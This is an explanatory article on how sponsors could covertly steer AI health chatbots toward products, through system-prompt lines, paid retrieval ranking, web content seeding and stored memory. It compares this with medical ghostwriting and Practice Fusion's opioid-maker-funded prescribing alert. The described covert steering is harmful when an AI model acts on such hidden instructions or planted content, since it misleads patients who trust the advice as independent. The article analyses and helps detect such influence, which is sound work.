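# Hidden sponsor influence on AI health advice

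## How a health chatbot's answer is put together and where a sponsor can change it

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people also ask about their symptoms. Others are dedicated health products from clinic groups, pharmacies or software companies. Both kinds run on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one word or part of a word at a time. Makers of drugs, supplements and medical devices, and the owners of clinics, have long paid to shape medical information that looked independent, and chatbots give them another way to do so. A company could pay for its product to come up more often in the answers without anyone having to tell the patient.

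The developer is the company that trains the language model. The deployer builds the model into a chatbot and sets the chatbot's instructions and sources. Sometimes one company does both. A sponsor pays or otherwise rewards someone who can make the chatbot recommend the sponsor's product more often.

Sponsor influence on health chatbots' answers is so far only a possibility. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) reports a non-exhaustive literature search, carried out in July 2026, that found only two studies of commercial patterns in consumer health answers. Neither showed a chatbot favouring a product because of who owned it or paid for it. One found that a language model's answers about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, were less commercially biased than ordinary search results, but it covered only seventeen questions and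 one family of models. The paper presents as established only that whoever runs a health chatbot can configure its output.

In an invented example, a patient with a long-term condition asks an assistant which medicine to start. Clinical guidance would allow any of four medicines, A, B, C and D, so these are the patient's acceptable options. They may differ in price or side effects, and Wójcik and colleagues avoid calling such a set "equivalent" because true equivalence is rare in medicine. The maker of A wants the assistant to name A more often.

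### From training to the answer

Training shapes much of the answer before the patient types anything. The developer trained the model on web pages, books, journal articles and other text, and what that text said about the four medicines affected the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If A has been on sale for thirty years and D for two, the training text probably mentions A far more often. The developer chooses this text, and outsiders usually learn little beyond the model's name and version. A sponsor could try to get a lot of favourable writing about A published before training starts. But A may also be prominent because doctors prescribe it often or because the evidence for it is good. According to Wójcik and colleagues, an outside auditor cannot trace a pattern in the answers back to the training data without the company's cooperation.

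The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and a deployer can sometimes add a round of its own. If the examples include many conversations that mention A first whenever all four medicines would do, the model could carry that habit into every later conversation. Anyone with access to the examples might spot the pattern, but the finished model contains no sentence about A to find, because fine-tuning only slightly changes the numbers that make up the model.

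The system prompt is text that the deployer places in front of every conversation. It might set a tone, list forbidden topics, or instruct the model to mention A first when several medicines would suit. The deployer can add or delete such a line in a minute. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. (It calls deployers "developers" because it is describing the customers who build on OpenAI's models.) OpenAI acknowledges that users typically see only the messages meant for them, may not know that other instructions exist, and may have goals that differ from the deployer's. The deployer may also not know about messages that OpenAI has inserted above its own.

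OpenAI replaced that text in October 2026, but the new version broadly keeps the ranking. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), companies that build on the models still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. There is little doubt that models can favour sponsored products, since *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reproduced earlier experiments on the effect with twelve models.

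Many assistants then search a collection of documents, or the web, and give the results to the model to answer from, a step called retrieval. Whoever runs the search, which may be the deployer or an outside search company, decides which documents are in the collection and how to rank them. The patient can see part of this step, because citations and links show which documents the answer rests on, but they don't show which documents the search passed over. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes how sponsors could pay to influence the ranking. The search system adds an advertiser's bid to each document's relevance score, so a sponsored document can rank above a more relevant one. The model answers from the documents it receives, and the reply looks the same as one without sponsored documents.

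Retrieved text is at the bottom of OpenAI's ranking, and the model is supposed to ignore any commands in it. This should protect the patient from a web page containing a command to recommend A. It protects much less against a page containing a good argument for A, because the purpose of retrieval is to let the model use such pages.

The conversation is the last text added to the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. It includes the patient's question and earlier messages, and in some products medical records or notes from previous chats. The patient wrote most of it and can reread it, so a sponsor will find it hard to change. Stored notes are the exception. Qiu and Mei point out that a brand association saved in an assistant's memory would affect all later conversations at no further cost.

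The model then writes the answer, choosing each word partly by chance, so a patient who asks twice may get A the first time and C the second. The product then adds things around the text. Wójcik and colleagues imagine two assistants that both reasonably suggest talking to a clinician. One of them puts a booking button for an affiliated clinic underneath and makes the patient search separately for any other clinic. An assistant could also describe A, B, C and D even-handedly but put an order button beside A alone. Everyone can see the button, though not the contract behind it, and a test of the text alone would miss the bias.

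One company may control several of these steps, for example by running the assistant, the clinic and the pharmacy. Wójcik and colleagues do not treat this as a sign of wrongdoing, because an integrated service may also get a patient treated sooner.

### The steering effect

Because answers vary from one run to the next, a single recommendation of A proves nothing. What matters is a difference between two probabilities, for the same question from the same patient:

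*steering effect = P(A recommended, with the sponsor's intervention) − P(A recommended, without it)*

In this example, each answer recommends one medicine. The assistant recommends A in 35% of its answers without any sponsor (the baseline) and in 45% with the sponsor's intervention, so the steering effect is 10 percentage points. For every 1,000 patients who ask, the assistant recommends A to about 100 more and B, C or D to about 100 fewer.

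Qiu and Mei define commercial influence by the same subtraction, holding the user and the situation fixed while only the intervention changes. A comparison between two companies' assistants does not meet that condition. If one recommends A in 45% of answers and the other in 35%, the gap could come from different training text, a different search engine or many other things, so it does not show the effect of a payment.

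The sponsor raised option A's share from 35% to 45%, an effect of ten points. An auditor who instead compared 45% with an even split, in which each of the four options gets 25%, would make that effect look twice as large as it is. The sponsor did not cause the gap between 25% and 35%, which existed before anyone paid. That gap may have a clinical reason, or A may just be famous.

A sponsor can also gain its ten percentage points without changing the model's weights or system prompt. Qiu and Mei split the probability of a recommendation into two parts: how likely the search is to return certain documents, and how likely the model is to recommend the product once it has them. Suppose one review favours product A, and the model recommends A 55% of the time with the review in its context and 30% without it. If ordinary ranking returns the review in one search out of five, A's overall share is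 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 30% = 35%. If the maker of A then pays for a better position and the review appears in three searches out of five, the share rises to 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 30% = 45%.

### Four ways for a brand to get ahead

The most familiar kind of sponsorship is a labelled advertisement beside the answer. A ChatGPT user who asks for a running plan might see a sponsored card for a fitness watch under the reply. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the model, which by default has no access to them. The patient choosing between A and D should not see an ad, because OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) exclude ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Qiu and Mei found that, as of May 2026, the major AI products with documented ads kept them visibly apart from the answers. If an ad is kept separate from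 the model, it does not steer the answer, though it may still influence the reader. If a deployer puts the ad's text into the model's context, the ad is no longer separate from the model, even though it is still labelled.

In undisclosed steering, the maker of A pays the deployer, the deployer adds its line to the system prompt, and A's share rises from 35% to 45% with no sign of the change in the answer. A deployer that owns the company behind A has the same motive without any outside payment, a variant Qiu and Mei call self-preferencing.

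A seller can also influence a chatbot's answers without involving the deployer. The maker of A hires writers to fill the web with articles and comparisons that retrieval is likely to pick up. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, and some of it is no worse than a clear, well-sourced product page. Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), doctors writing about eye care, worry about more manipulative uses. In *Advertising and large language models*, they imagine a patient who asks a chatbot for the best retinal surgeon in Australia after somebody with enough money has flooded the internet with reviews and embellished achievements. The paper presents an argument and doesn't measure the effect, but the example shows how sellers could still influence a chatbot whose deployer turns down every sponsor.

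Finally, a model may favor a brand without anyone paying for it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while random choice would have picked it in about a tenth of them. Four established medicines would presumably divide the recommendations more evenly, since the contrast between real and invented brands is extreme. In medicine, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models on mental health questions, concludes that, whatever the cause, the model becomes an "unwitting sales representative for a particular manufacturer" when someone is trying to learn about mental health and its treatment.

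With the invented figures for A, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Who receives the sponsor's money | A's share of recommendations | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement that the model cannot see | The deployer, openly | 35% before and after | None |
| Undisclosed steering | The deployer or developer, out of sight | 35%, then 45% | 10 points |
| Seller's content that retrieval picks up | Writers and marketers | 35%, then 45% | 10 points |
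| Brand preference nobody paid for | Nobody | 35%, where an even split gives 25% | None |

A patient who reads a recommendation for A cannot tell whether it results from a contract, a marketing campaign or A simply being well known, though the law does not treat the three alike.

### Why health advice is exposed

Economists call medical advice a credence good, meaning that the buyer has to take its quality on trust even after using it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant knows by the end of the evening whether the recommendation was good. But a patient who starts a recommended drug and feels better two months later still does not know whether another drug would have worked sooner, or whether the condition would have cleared up by itself. If the drug fails, the patient learns little more, because good medicines fail in some patients.

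Crossman and colleagues observe that people with a page of search results could compare several sources before deciding which to trust, whereas a chatbot compresses the sources into a single account. Without that comparison, a patient who has never heard of C will not notice that the answer omits it.

Doctors and researchers who grade the answers may not notice either. They mostly check whether each answer is accurate and safe, and A is an acceptable medicine for this patient. An assistant that recommends A 45% of the time would pass on every answer, as it did at 35%. Graders would see the change only by counting recommendations across many answers. Wójcik and colleagues add that studies of health chatbots seldom record even the product version or the retrieval settings, which makes it hard to reconstruct a before-and-after comparison.

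Steering a patient among options that guidance accepts does less harm than giving a wrong dose. The patient may still pay more than necessary or have a side effect that B would have avoided, and a popular assistant repeats the tilt with many patients. A tilt can also be innocent, because A may be the only one of the four that the patient's insurer covers, or the only one in stock. Wójcik and colleagues would therefore count a difference in where an assistant sends people as an advantage for its owner only if it persists after allowing for eligibility, availability, cost, coverage and geography. Even then, they treat it as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent.

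## How sponsors shaped medical articles and prescribing software

Company emails, plans and price lists, made public by lawsuits and a criminal investigation, prove that two older forms of sponsor influence were intentional. In ghostwriting, a sponsor or its contractor secretly writes a medical article that appears under other people's names. More recently, a drug company paid a software firm for an alert that appeared on doctors' screens while they were treating patients. In both practices, a sponsor paid to put its message where doctors expected independent advice, though neither involved a language model.

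### From a marketing plan to a journal article

The fullest record concerns hormone therapy for menopause. The drug company Wyeth sold Premarin, an estrogen pill, and Prempro, which adds a second hormone. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued over breast cancer that developed while they were taking Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the litigation and persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010) uses them to trace articles from the first plan to their delivery to doctors. Fugh-Berman had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, so the interpretation calls for some caution, but much of the account quotes the companies directly.

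The work started with a publication plan, which lists the marketing messages a company wants in print and the articles and conference posters that will carry them. Wyeth's main contractor was DesignWrite, which produces medical publications for drug makers. DesignWrite offered to help choose the data, recruit the authors and pick the journals. In a 1997 proposal, it admitted that hormone therapy "continues to be a drug in search of a disease". Yet in its publication plan of the same year, it promised to demonstrate benefits against heart disease, Alzheimer's disease and colon cancer.

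Articles had a legal advantage over advertisements. A US drug company may not promote a medicine for uses the Food and Drug Administration has not approved, but an article in a medical journal doesn't count as promotion. So Wyeth could pay for reviews suggesting that hormones might prevent dementia or improve ageing skin, even though it could not advertise Prempro for either purpose. Reviews also helped where no trial supported the message, and a planner wrote, "Fill the gap with review papers".

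A DesignWrite employee drafted each article and sent it to Wyeth. The second draft incorporated Wyeth's comments, and only this company-approved version went to the academic who would be named as its author. Any comments from the academic went into a third draft, which DesignWrite helped submit. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro and $20,000, later $25,000, for a review article. Between 1997 and 2003, it produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products.

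Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the named authors, but they gained a publication, which counts towards an academic career. In return, the sponsor could use a name that readers trusted. According to *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, companies use academic experts' names because readers presume that these experts are independent.

Some academics signed without objection, but others were less compliant. When a DesignWrite employee told one prospective co-author that "we become your postdocs", the academic wrote back to check that she would be more of an editor than a writer. She then found factual errors in the outline and too much emphasis on hormones, and would not agree to authorship until DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. Another academic tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author.

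The companies generally tolerated revisions that did not change the marketing message. At a planning meeting in 2002, they agreed that an author could shorten a paper on bone loss, provided it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective prevention. A Wyeth employee explained that new authors could reuse the ghostwriter's draft as it stood before the first academic modified it, because "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication".

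The sponsor stayed involved during peer review because its ghostwriters also answered the reviewers. One reviewer wanted to change a statement that nobody had established a definite causal link between estrogen and breast cancer. The ghostwriters replied that the suggestion was "not justified". The journal received both the article and the reply under an academic's name.

The last step was to get the articles to doctors. In April 2001 Wyeth and DesignWrite held a forum on breast cancer and chose its speakers, topics and key messages. DesignWrite turned the talks into articles for a supplement, a separately bound issue that carries a journal's name and that a company often pays for. Wyeth spent $413,140.60 on the meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors, or about $3.23 for each of the 128,000 physicians to whom the supplement was sent. Wyeth bought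 another 1,500 copies for its sales force. Doctors could also take an accompanying test for educational credit, in which they scored points for answers that repeated the key messages.

A printed notice acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and attributed the opinions to the authors. It did not mention DesignWrite, which had received $25,000 per article, so even a careful reader who knew the source of the money would have been wrong about who did the writing.

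### What the planning papers prove

Fugh-Berman could compare the supplement's surviving outline with what the companies printed. The companies planned to argue in one article that studies of hormones and breast cancer "fail to provide definitive evidence of causality". The printed version told doctors that any increase in risk "must be small". In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that hormone therapy reduced fractures but raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease.

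Wyeth's handling of a competing drug is stronger evidence of sponsor influence than praise for hormone therapy alone, since some doctors sincerely believed in the therapy. Wyeth planned negative messages about raloxifene, an osteoporosis drug from a newer class, and a ghostwritten 1999 article warned that the risks and benefits of the class needed better evaluation. But Wyeth was developing its own drug in that class, and its planners decided to suggest that future ones might be better. In 2001 another article under the same academic's name described the next generation as "eagerly anticipated". New evidence could also have softened the academic's view in those two years, but Wyeth had a commercial reason for the change, recorded in its planning papers.

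The effect on prescriptions is much less certain. Fugh-Berman concludes that marketing messages in journals "almost certainly contributed" to the use of hormones by millions of women with no medical need for them. That inference is reasonable, but advertising, sales visits and sincere belief also encouraged hormone use, and the documents provide no way to separate their effects. *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011) reports that about half of US gynecologists still distrusted the Women's Health Initiative years later. The articles may have helped cause that distrust, but an opinion survey cannot show how much.

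### Other medicines, and a weed killer

*Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* lists well-documented cases of ghostwriting for drugs other than hormone therapy, including the antidepressants sertraline and paroxetine, the painkiller rofecoxib and the epilepsy drug gabapentin. Court files on several other medicines were still sealed when it was published. Fugh-Berman quotes the 2004 marketing plan for another antidepressant, Lexapro, whose maker planned to include its messages in articles "developed by (or ghostwritten for) thought leaders".

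Most of this evidence comes from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over internal documents. Krimsky (2018) traces similar revelations to litigation over lead, asbestos and tobacco. The known cases are therefore skewed toward products that may have hurt people, because those are the ones people sue over. A ghostwritten review of a harmless but overpriced drug would probably never reach a court.

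The history of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup, shows how long a ghostwritten article can last, though glyphosate is not a medicine. In 2000, three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, published a review concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017, a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer, brought out internal Monsanto emails. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee suggested keeping down the cost of a new paper by having Monsanto write it. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

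The email became public in 2017, but the journal did nothing for eight years. Two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, traced the article's later influence in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). The ghostwritten article ranked in the top 0.1% of the academic literature on glyphosate by citations, and the vast majority of papers citing it gave no indication that it was ghostwritten. Public health agencies also kept citing it without caveats. Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors kept it out.

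Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal in July 2025. According to Retraction Watch, the editor, Martin van den Berg, said this was the first complaint he had received, and the retraction notice appeared online that November. By then the article had 614 citations. Nestle (2026) reproduces several of the stated grounds, including that the authors may have received undisclosed payment from Monsanto and that nobody could tell which parts its employees had written.

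In a July 2026 editorial, *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call the retraction censorship because the journal identified no fraud or scientific flaw. They add that regulators and expert panels with access to all the data reached conclusions similar to the paper's. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, points out that the paper's acknowledgements thanked Monsanto scientists for their contributions. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, however, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

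Whether Monsanto wrote the review doesn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer, because a ghostwritten article can be correct. Hidden authorship is harmful because it leads readers to give the article too much weight. Anyone who took the review for the judgement of three independent scientists mistook the manufacturer's opinion for an independent one.

It can be hard to prove who wrote an article, even with the emails. The same Monsanto employee named other scientists as possible signatories, and the publisher Taylor & Francis is now examining two of their articles, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Authors on both articles stand by their work, and one article openly listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author. The email shows that someone at Monsanto considered the arrangement, but it does not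 show that these authors accepted it.

### How common it was, and what the rules changed

*Medical Ghost-Writing* cites studies and commentaries that estimate that between 11% and 50% of research is ghostwritten. The range is so wide, and partly based on opinion, that the true share remains unknown, as Fugh-Berman also concludes. Surveys depend on authors admitting to something discreditable. File records are no more reliable. Editors can sometimes find a drug company's name in the hidden properties of a Word file, but one ghostwriter was told to replace the employees' names there with the official authors' names.

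Journals responded mainly with rules on authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accept responsibility for it. Hired writers who do not meet that standard belong in the acknowledgements. Under Good Publication Practice, voluntary guidelines for company-sponsored research, companies should also disclose a writer's help and who paid for it.

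These rules permit professional writers. *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009) defines ghostwriting as a substantial contribution without attribution or disclosure, and notes that many journals accept a writer whose role the article acknowledges. A company may still plan an article, pay for the first draft and recruit an academic to revise it, as long as everyone contributes enough and the disclosures are complete. The rules address concealment but leave most of the sponsor's influence over the message in place.

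There is little evidence that they reduced even the concealment. In *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), the editors of *PLoS Medicine* saw "few solutions in sight" two years after publishing the Wyeth papers, and *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* likewise found that little had changed. Both are judgements by critics of the practice, and neither compares rates before and after a rule came in. The rules have an obvious weakness, since a journal usually has to take the authors' word. One of the glyphosate articles under investigation, published in 2013, states that its two authors were solely responsible for the writing. The statement may well be true, but the publisher is still checking it thirteen years after publication.

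### The alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping electronic health records, and tens of thousands of clinicians used it. The company earned part of its income from drug makers, which paid it to create clinical decision support alerts, messages that prompt a doctor to consider a test or treatment for the patient they are seeing.

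The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted is true, describes how one of these alerts came about. It calls the customer only "Pharma Co. X". The customer was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, which pleaded guilty over the payments in November 2020, according to the department's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

The two companies began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment but did not pursue it. Christina Nolan, the federal prosecutor in Vermont, said at a press conference that the drug company "was uninterested" in an alert about the risks of opioids, VTDigger reported. In April 2014, two years before the alert went live, a colleague at Practice Fusion warned the salesperson in charge that influencing clinical decisions with sponsored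 money had "legal implications", whereas a marketing program could display a banner.

Doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids, and Purdue's marketers wanted to reverse the decline in doses. Practice Fusion proposed an alert that would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which are less dangerous than extended-release ones but earned Purdue less. Its staff estimated that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. "Don't include the ROI in the proposal", one of them wrote. The staff planned to explain the return on investment in person. They added a research study to the offer, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

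Purdue agreed in a March 2016 contract to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for work on the alert and $144,600 was for an analysis of past data. The contract stated that the project would follow national guidelines and not encourage the use of any Purdue product. The internal summary of the first design call defined success as "increased prescriptions" for Purdue's medicines.

The finished program had three parts. The first prompted doctors to record a pain score. The second suggested a longer questionnaire for patients who had been diagnosed with chronic pain or had scored four or more out of ten at least twice within three months. The third called for a treatment plan and offered a drop-down menu that included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". A Purdue marketing employee had asked for the program to include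 extended-release opioids.

Nothing on the menu was false, and it did not mention OxyContin or any other brand. But Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so most of any growth in the class would go to Purdue. An auditor who only counted brand names would have missed this benefit to the sponsor.

The menu conflicted with federal prescribing guidance. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, where they did prescribe opioids, to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read this guidance while they were designing the alert and left its recommendations out. The menu presented extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, even for patients whose pain was not severe.

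The alert went live in July 2016. By the end of November, it had appeared during 21 million visits and reached 97,000 clinicians. It fired about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in the spring of 2019. Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. In its criminal charges, the Department of Justice (2020) also alleged tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

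That larger figure comes from comparing doctors who saw the alert with doctors who did not. The alert depended on pain scores and diagnoses, so doctors with many patients in pain would have seen it more often and would probably have prescribed more opioids anyway, which may explain some of the gap. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because Practice Fusion told Purdue that prescribing had shifted from immediate-release to extended-release opioids since the alert began.

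Even if the allegation is right, each alert had a tiny effect. The 230 million alerts would have led to fewer than 100,000 extra prescriptions, which is less than one for every 2,000 times a doctor saw the message. No doctor could have noticed a change that small in their own prescribing.

According to the charges, the companies presented a poster at a symposium showing that the share of recorded care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. They did not analyse actual opioid prescriptions. They also did not mention on the poster that marketers had helped to design the program and that marketing budgets had paid for it.

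### How investigators found it

The investigation of Practice Fusion began in 2017 with an inquiry into whether its software complied with a federal certification program, rather than with the alert, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Allscripts' Practice Fusion receives grand jury subpoena related to EHR certification*. Investigators then demanded more documents, and by March 2019 a grand jury subpoena also covered illegal payments.

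According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), Practice Fusion volunteered nothing, repeatedly told the government that it had found nothing troubling, and tried to limit the documents it handed over. In November 2018 prosecutors told the company in writing that they did not regard it as cooperating, then ran part of the investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only after prosecutors announced in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. It also removed its sponsored alerts.

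In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million: a criminal fine of $25,398,300, forfeiture of the $959,700 it had received, and $118,642,000 to settle civil claims. The criminal charges concerned kickbacks, which are payments for recommending products that federal health programs buy. The civil settlement also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, but Practice Fusion did not admit liability for those. Practice Fusion also had to get an independent body's approval before using any new sponsored alert.

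Comparable cases are rare, or at least rarely discovered. *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US* counted six software vendors that had settled with the Justice Department for a total of $379.8 million, and only one of the cases concerned influence on prescribing. Alerts can also be biased without a bribe. *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories* argues that the interests of hospitals and doctors can shape them, sometimes inadvertently and often without the recipient's knowledge.

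### How far the comparison with language models goes

A ghostwritten article deceives readers about who wrote it, whereas a patient using a chatbot knows that a program produced the answer but not who wrote the instruction behind it. Practice Fusion's alert is the closer precedent, because doctors knew that the message came from their software and had no reason to suspect that a marketing department was involved. A notice that an answer comes from an AI system would help about as much as the notice in Wyeth's supplement, which was accurate but left out the most important information.

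Wyeth had to rely on professors for credibility, and they could refuse. Practice Fusion and Purdue relied on clinical guidelines and on an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whose warnings they left out. A chatbot could likewise gain credibility without any academic's agreement, by citing real guidelines or carrying a respected clinic's name. Its users may also be easier to influence. The doctors who saw the opioid alert had the training to overrule it, but most patients know much less about medicine.

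Sponsor influence on AI advice also requires fewer people, since a few employees could add a line to a system prompt. A ghostwritten article passed through a writer, a marketing team, an academic, an editor and reviewers, any of whom could object or tell others. Practice Fusion falls in between, with salespeople, doctors and lawyers at two companies, some of whom put doubts in writing. Five months after the alert began, a Purdue lawyer considered pausing it, but it ran for over two more years.

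The cost of reaching a reader has fallen steeply. Wyeth paid about $3.23 for each doctor who received its supplement. Purdue paid $959,700, or less than half a cent for each alert. Adding an instruction to a chatbot takes almost no labour, however many patients use it. Sponsors might still pay a lot, because a chatbot company could justify its price by the extra sales it expects, as Practice Fusion did.

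A printed article is the same for every reader, so Fugh-Berman could compare it with the plan. The opioid menu was also fixed, and one screenshot would have preserved it. A chatbot's answers vary even without a sponsor, so an investigator needs either the instruction itself or many repeated answers to detect a sponsor's influence. If the effect were as small as the one prosecutors alleged for the opioid alert, detecting it from answers alone would take a very large number of them.

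Variation makes steering harder to prove but may make it easier to undo. Journals and agencies kept citing the glyphosate review after its origins were known, and its retraction cannot remove it from the papers that relied on it. A deployer can delete an instruction, and the next patient gets an answer unaffected by it. But a deployer can also delete an instruction to hide what it did, unless it has to keep old versions of its prompts.

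A deal between two companies produces emails, invoices and sales forecasts, whatever the technology. Practice Fusion's settlement required it to put more than 400 such documents online (Department of Justice, *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.'s Resolution*, 2020). Similar documents would be the best evidence against a chatbot company, if someone with legal powers had a reason to request them. The contract alone could mislead, since Practice Fusion's included a promise not to promote Purdue's products. A company can also favour its own clinic or pharmacy without any contract with a sponsor.

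Old ghostwritten articles may also influence chatbots directly. Kaurov and Oreskes point out that Wikipedia, which cited the glyphosate review, is part of many AI models' training data, and search can also bring such articles into an answer. Nobody has measured how much a ghostwritten article changes what a model recommends. If there is an effect, it would already be in the baseline and would look like an unsponsored preference.

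## Who pays for AI health assistants and what they promise

Like Practice Fusion, OpenEvidence gives doctors free software and takes drug companies' money, but it does so openly, by selling advertisements. Its software is a chatbot that answers questions from the medical literature. In December 2026 it offered US hospitals a free connection to their electronic health records, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026). *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that hospitals pay no licence or integration fees and that doctors get evidence in the context of the patient's record. A company funded by advertising will therefore be working inside electronic health records, where Practice Fusion's alert once appeared. That is not evidence of whether OpenEvidence would sell its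 answers, which it has promised in writing not to do.

### Assistants for doctors

OpenEvidence told NBC News in May 2026 that about 65% of US doctors used it, in almost 27 million clinical encounters in April alone, according to beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*. By the company's own count, that is about 650,000 physicians, with another 1.2 million users abroad, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The share was 50% seven months earlier, according to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*.

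OpenEvidence's revenue figures come from unnamed sources. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians' medical search* put advertising income at about $150 million a year. PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026) reported that total revenue was running at about $300 million a year by July 2026, double the rate seven months earlier. Both articles cite the news site The Information.

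The $300 million comes to about $460 for each of 650,000 US doctors. UpToDate, the reference work that many hospitals buy for their staff, costs $579 a year, according to *OpenEvidence*, a product review by a librarian and a library assistant (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026). Advertisers therefore pay roughly what a doctor's own subscription might cost. July's revenue divided by April's encounters is a little under a dollar per encounter, whereas Purdue paid less than half a cent each time its alert fired. The comparison is rough, since some of the revenue may not come from advertising, but it suggests that drug and device companies put a high value on a doctor's attention during a consultation.

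Advertisers can pay to reach a doctor based on what the doctor is doing. Doceree, an advertising network, sends messages triggered by the clinical context. Its *Ad Placement Policy* (2025), which publishers that carry the messages must follow, lists message types called Co-Pay Spark, Trial Spark and Drug Spark.

OpenEvidence's competitors include Doximity, an online network for doctors that sells marketing to drug makers and hospitals. According to an article on Doximity's site, practising physicians continuously review the answers of its assistant, Doximity Ask, for accuracy, completeness and potential bias. Reviewers could catch an answer that unfairly favours one drug, but they would probably miss a change in how often the assistant names a drug that is an acceptable choice.

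UpToDate uses the older model, in which readers or their hospitals pay. More than three million healthcare providers use it, and its articles list their authors and the authors' disclosures. Martyniuk and McNeil found neither in OpenEvidence's answers. A subscription removes the need to please advertisers, but a publisher could also accept a sponsor's money.

### General chatbots

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan, as Crossman and colleagues note. By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that in October the company had more than 100,000 advertisers and sold ads in 83 countries.

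The latest figure for ChatGPT's ad revenue is $3 billion a year. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave it in early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). It projects the pace just after the Cyber Monday sales over a full year. Before the holidays, the rate was $2 billion. Both figures cover ads for every kind of product, so they don't measure health advertising.

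OpenAI has loosened its rules on health ads since first publishing them in March 2026. In April it narrowed its ban on ads in conversations involving medical advice to cover only sensitive ones. Under its November 2026 policy, a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad. The policy would apparently allow a supplement ad below a general question about sleep, but not below a message about the user's own serious illness.

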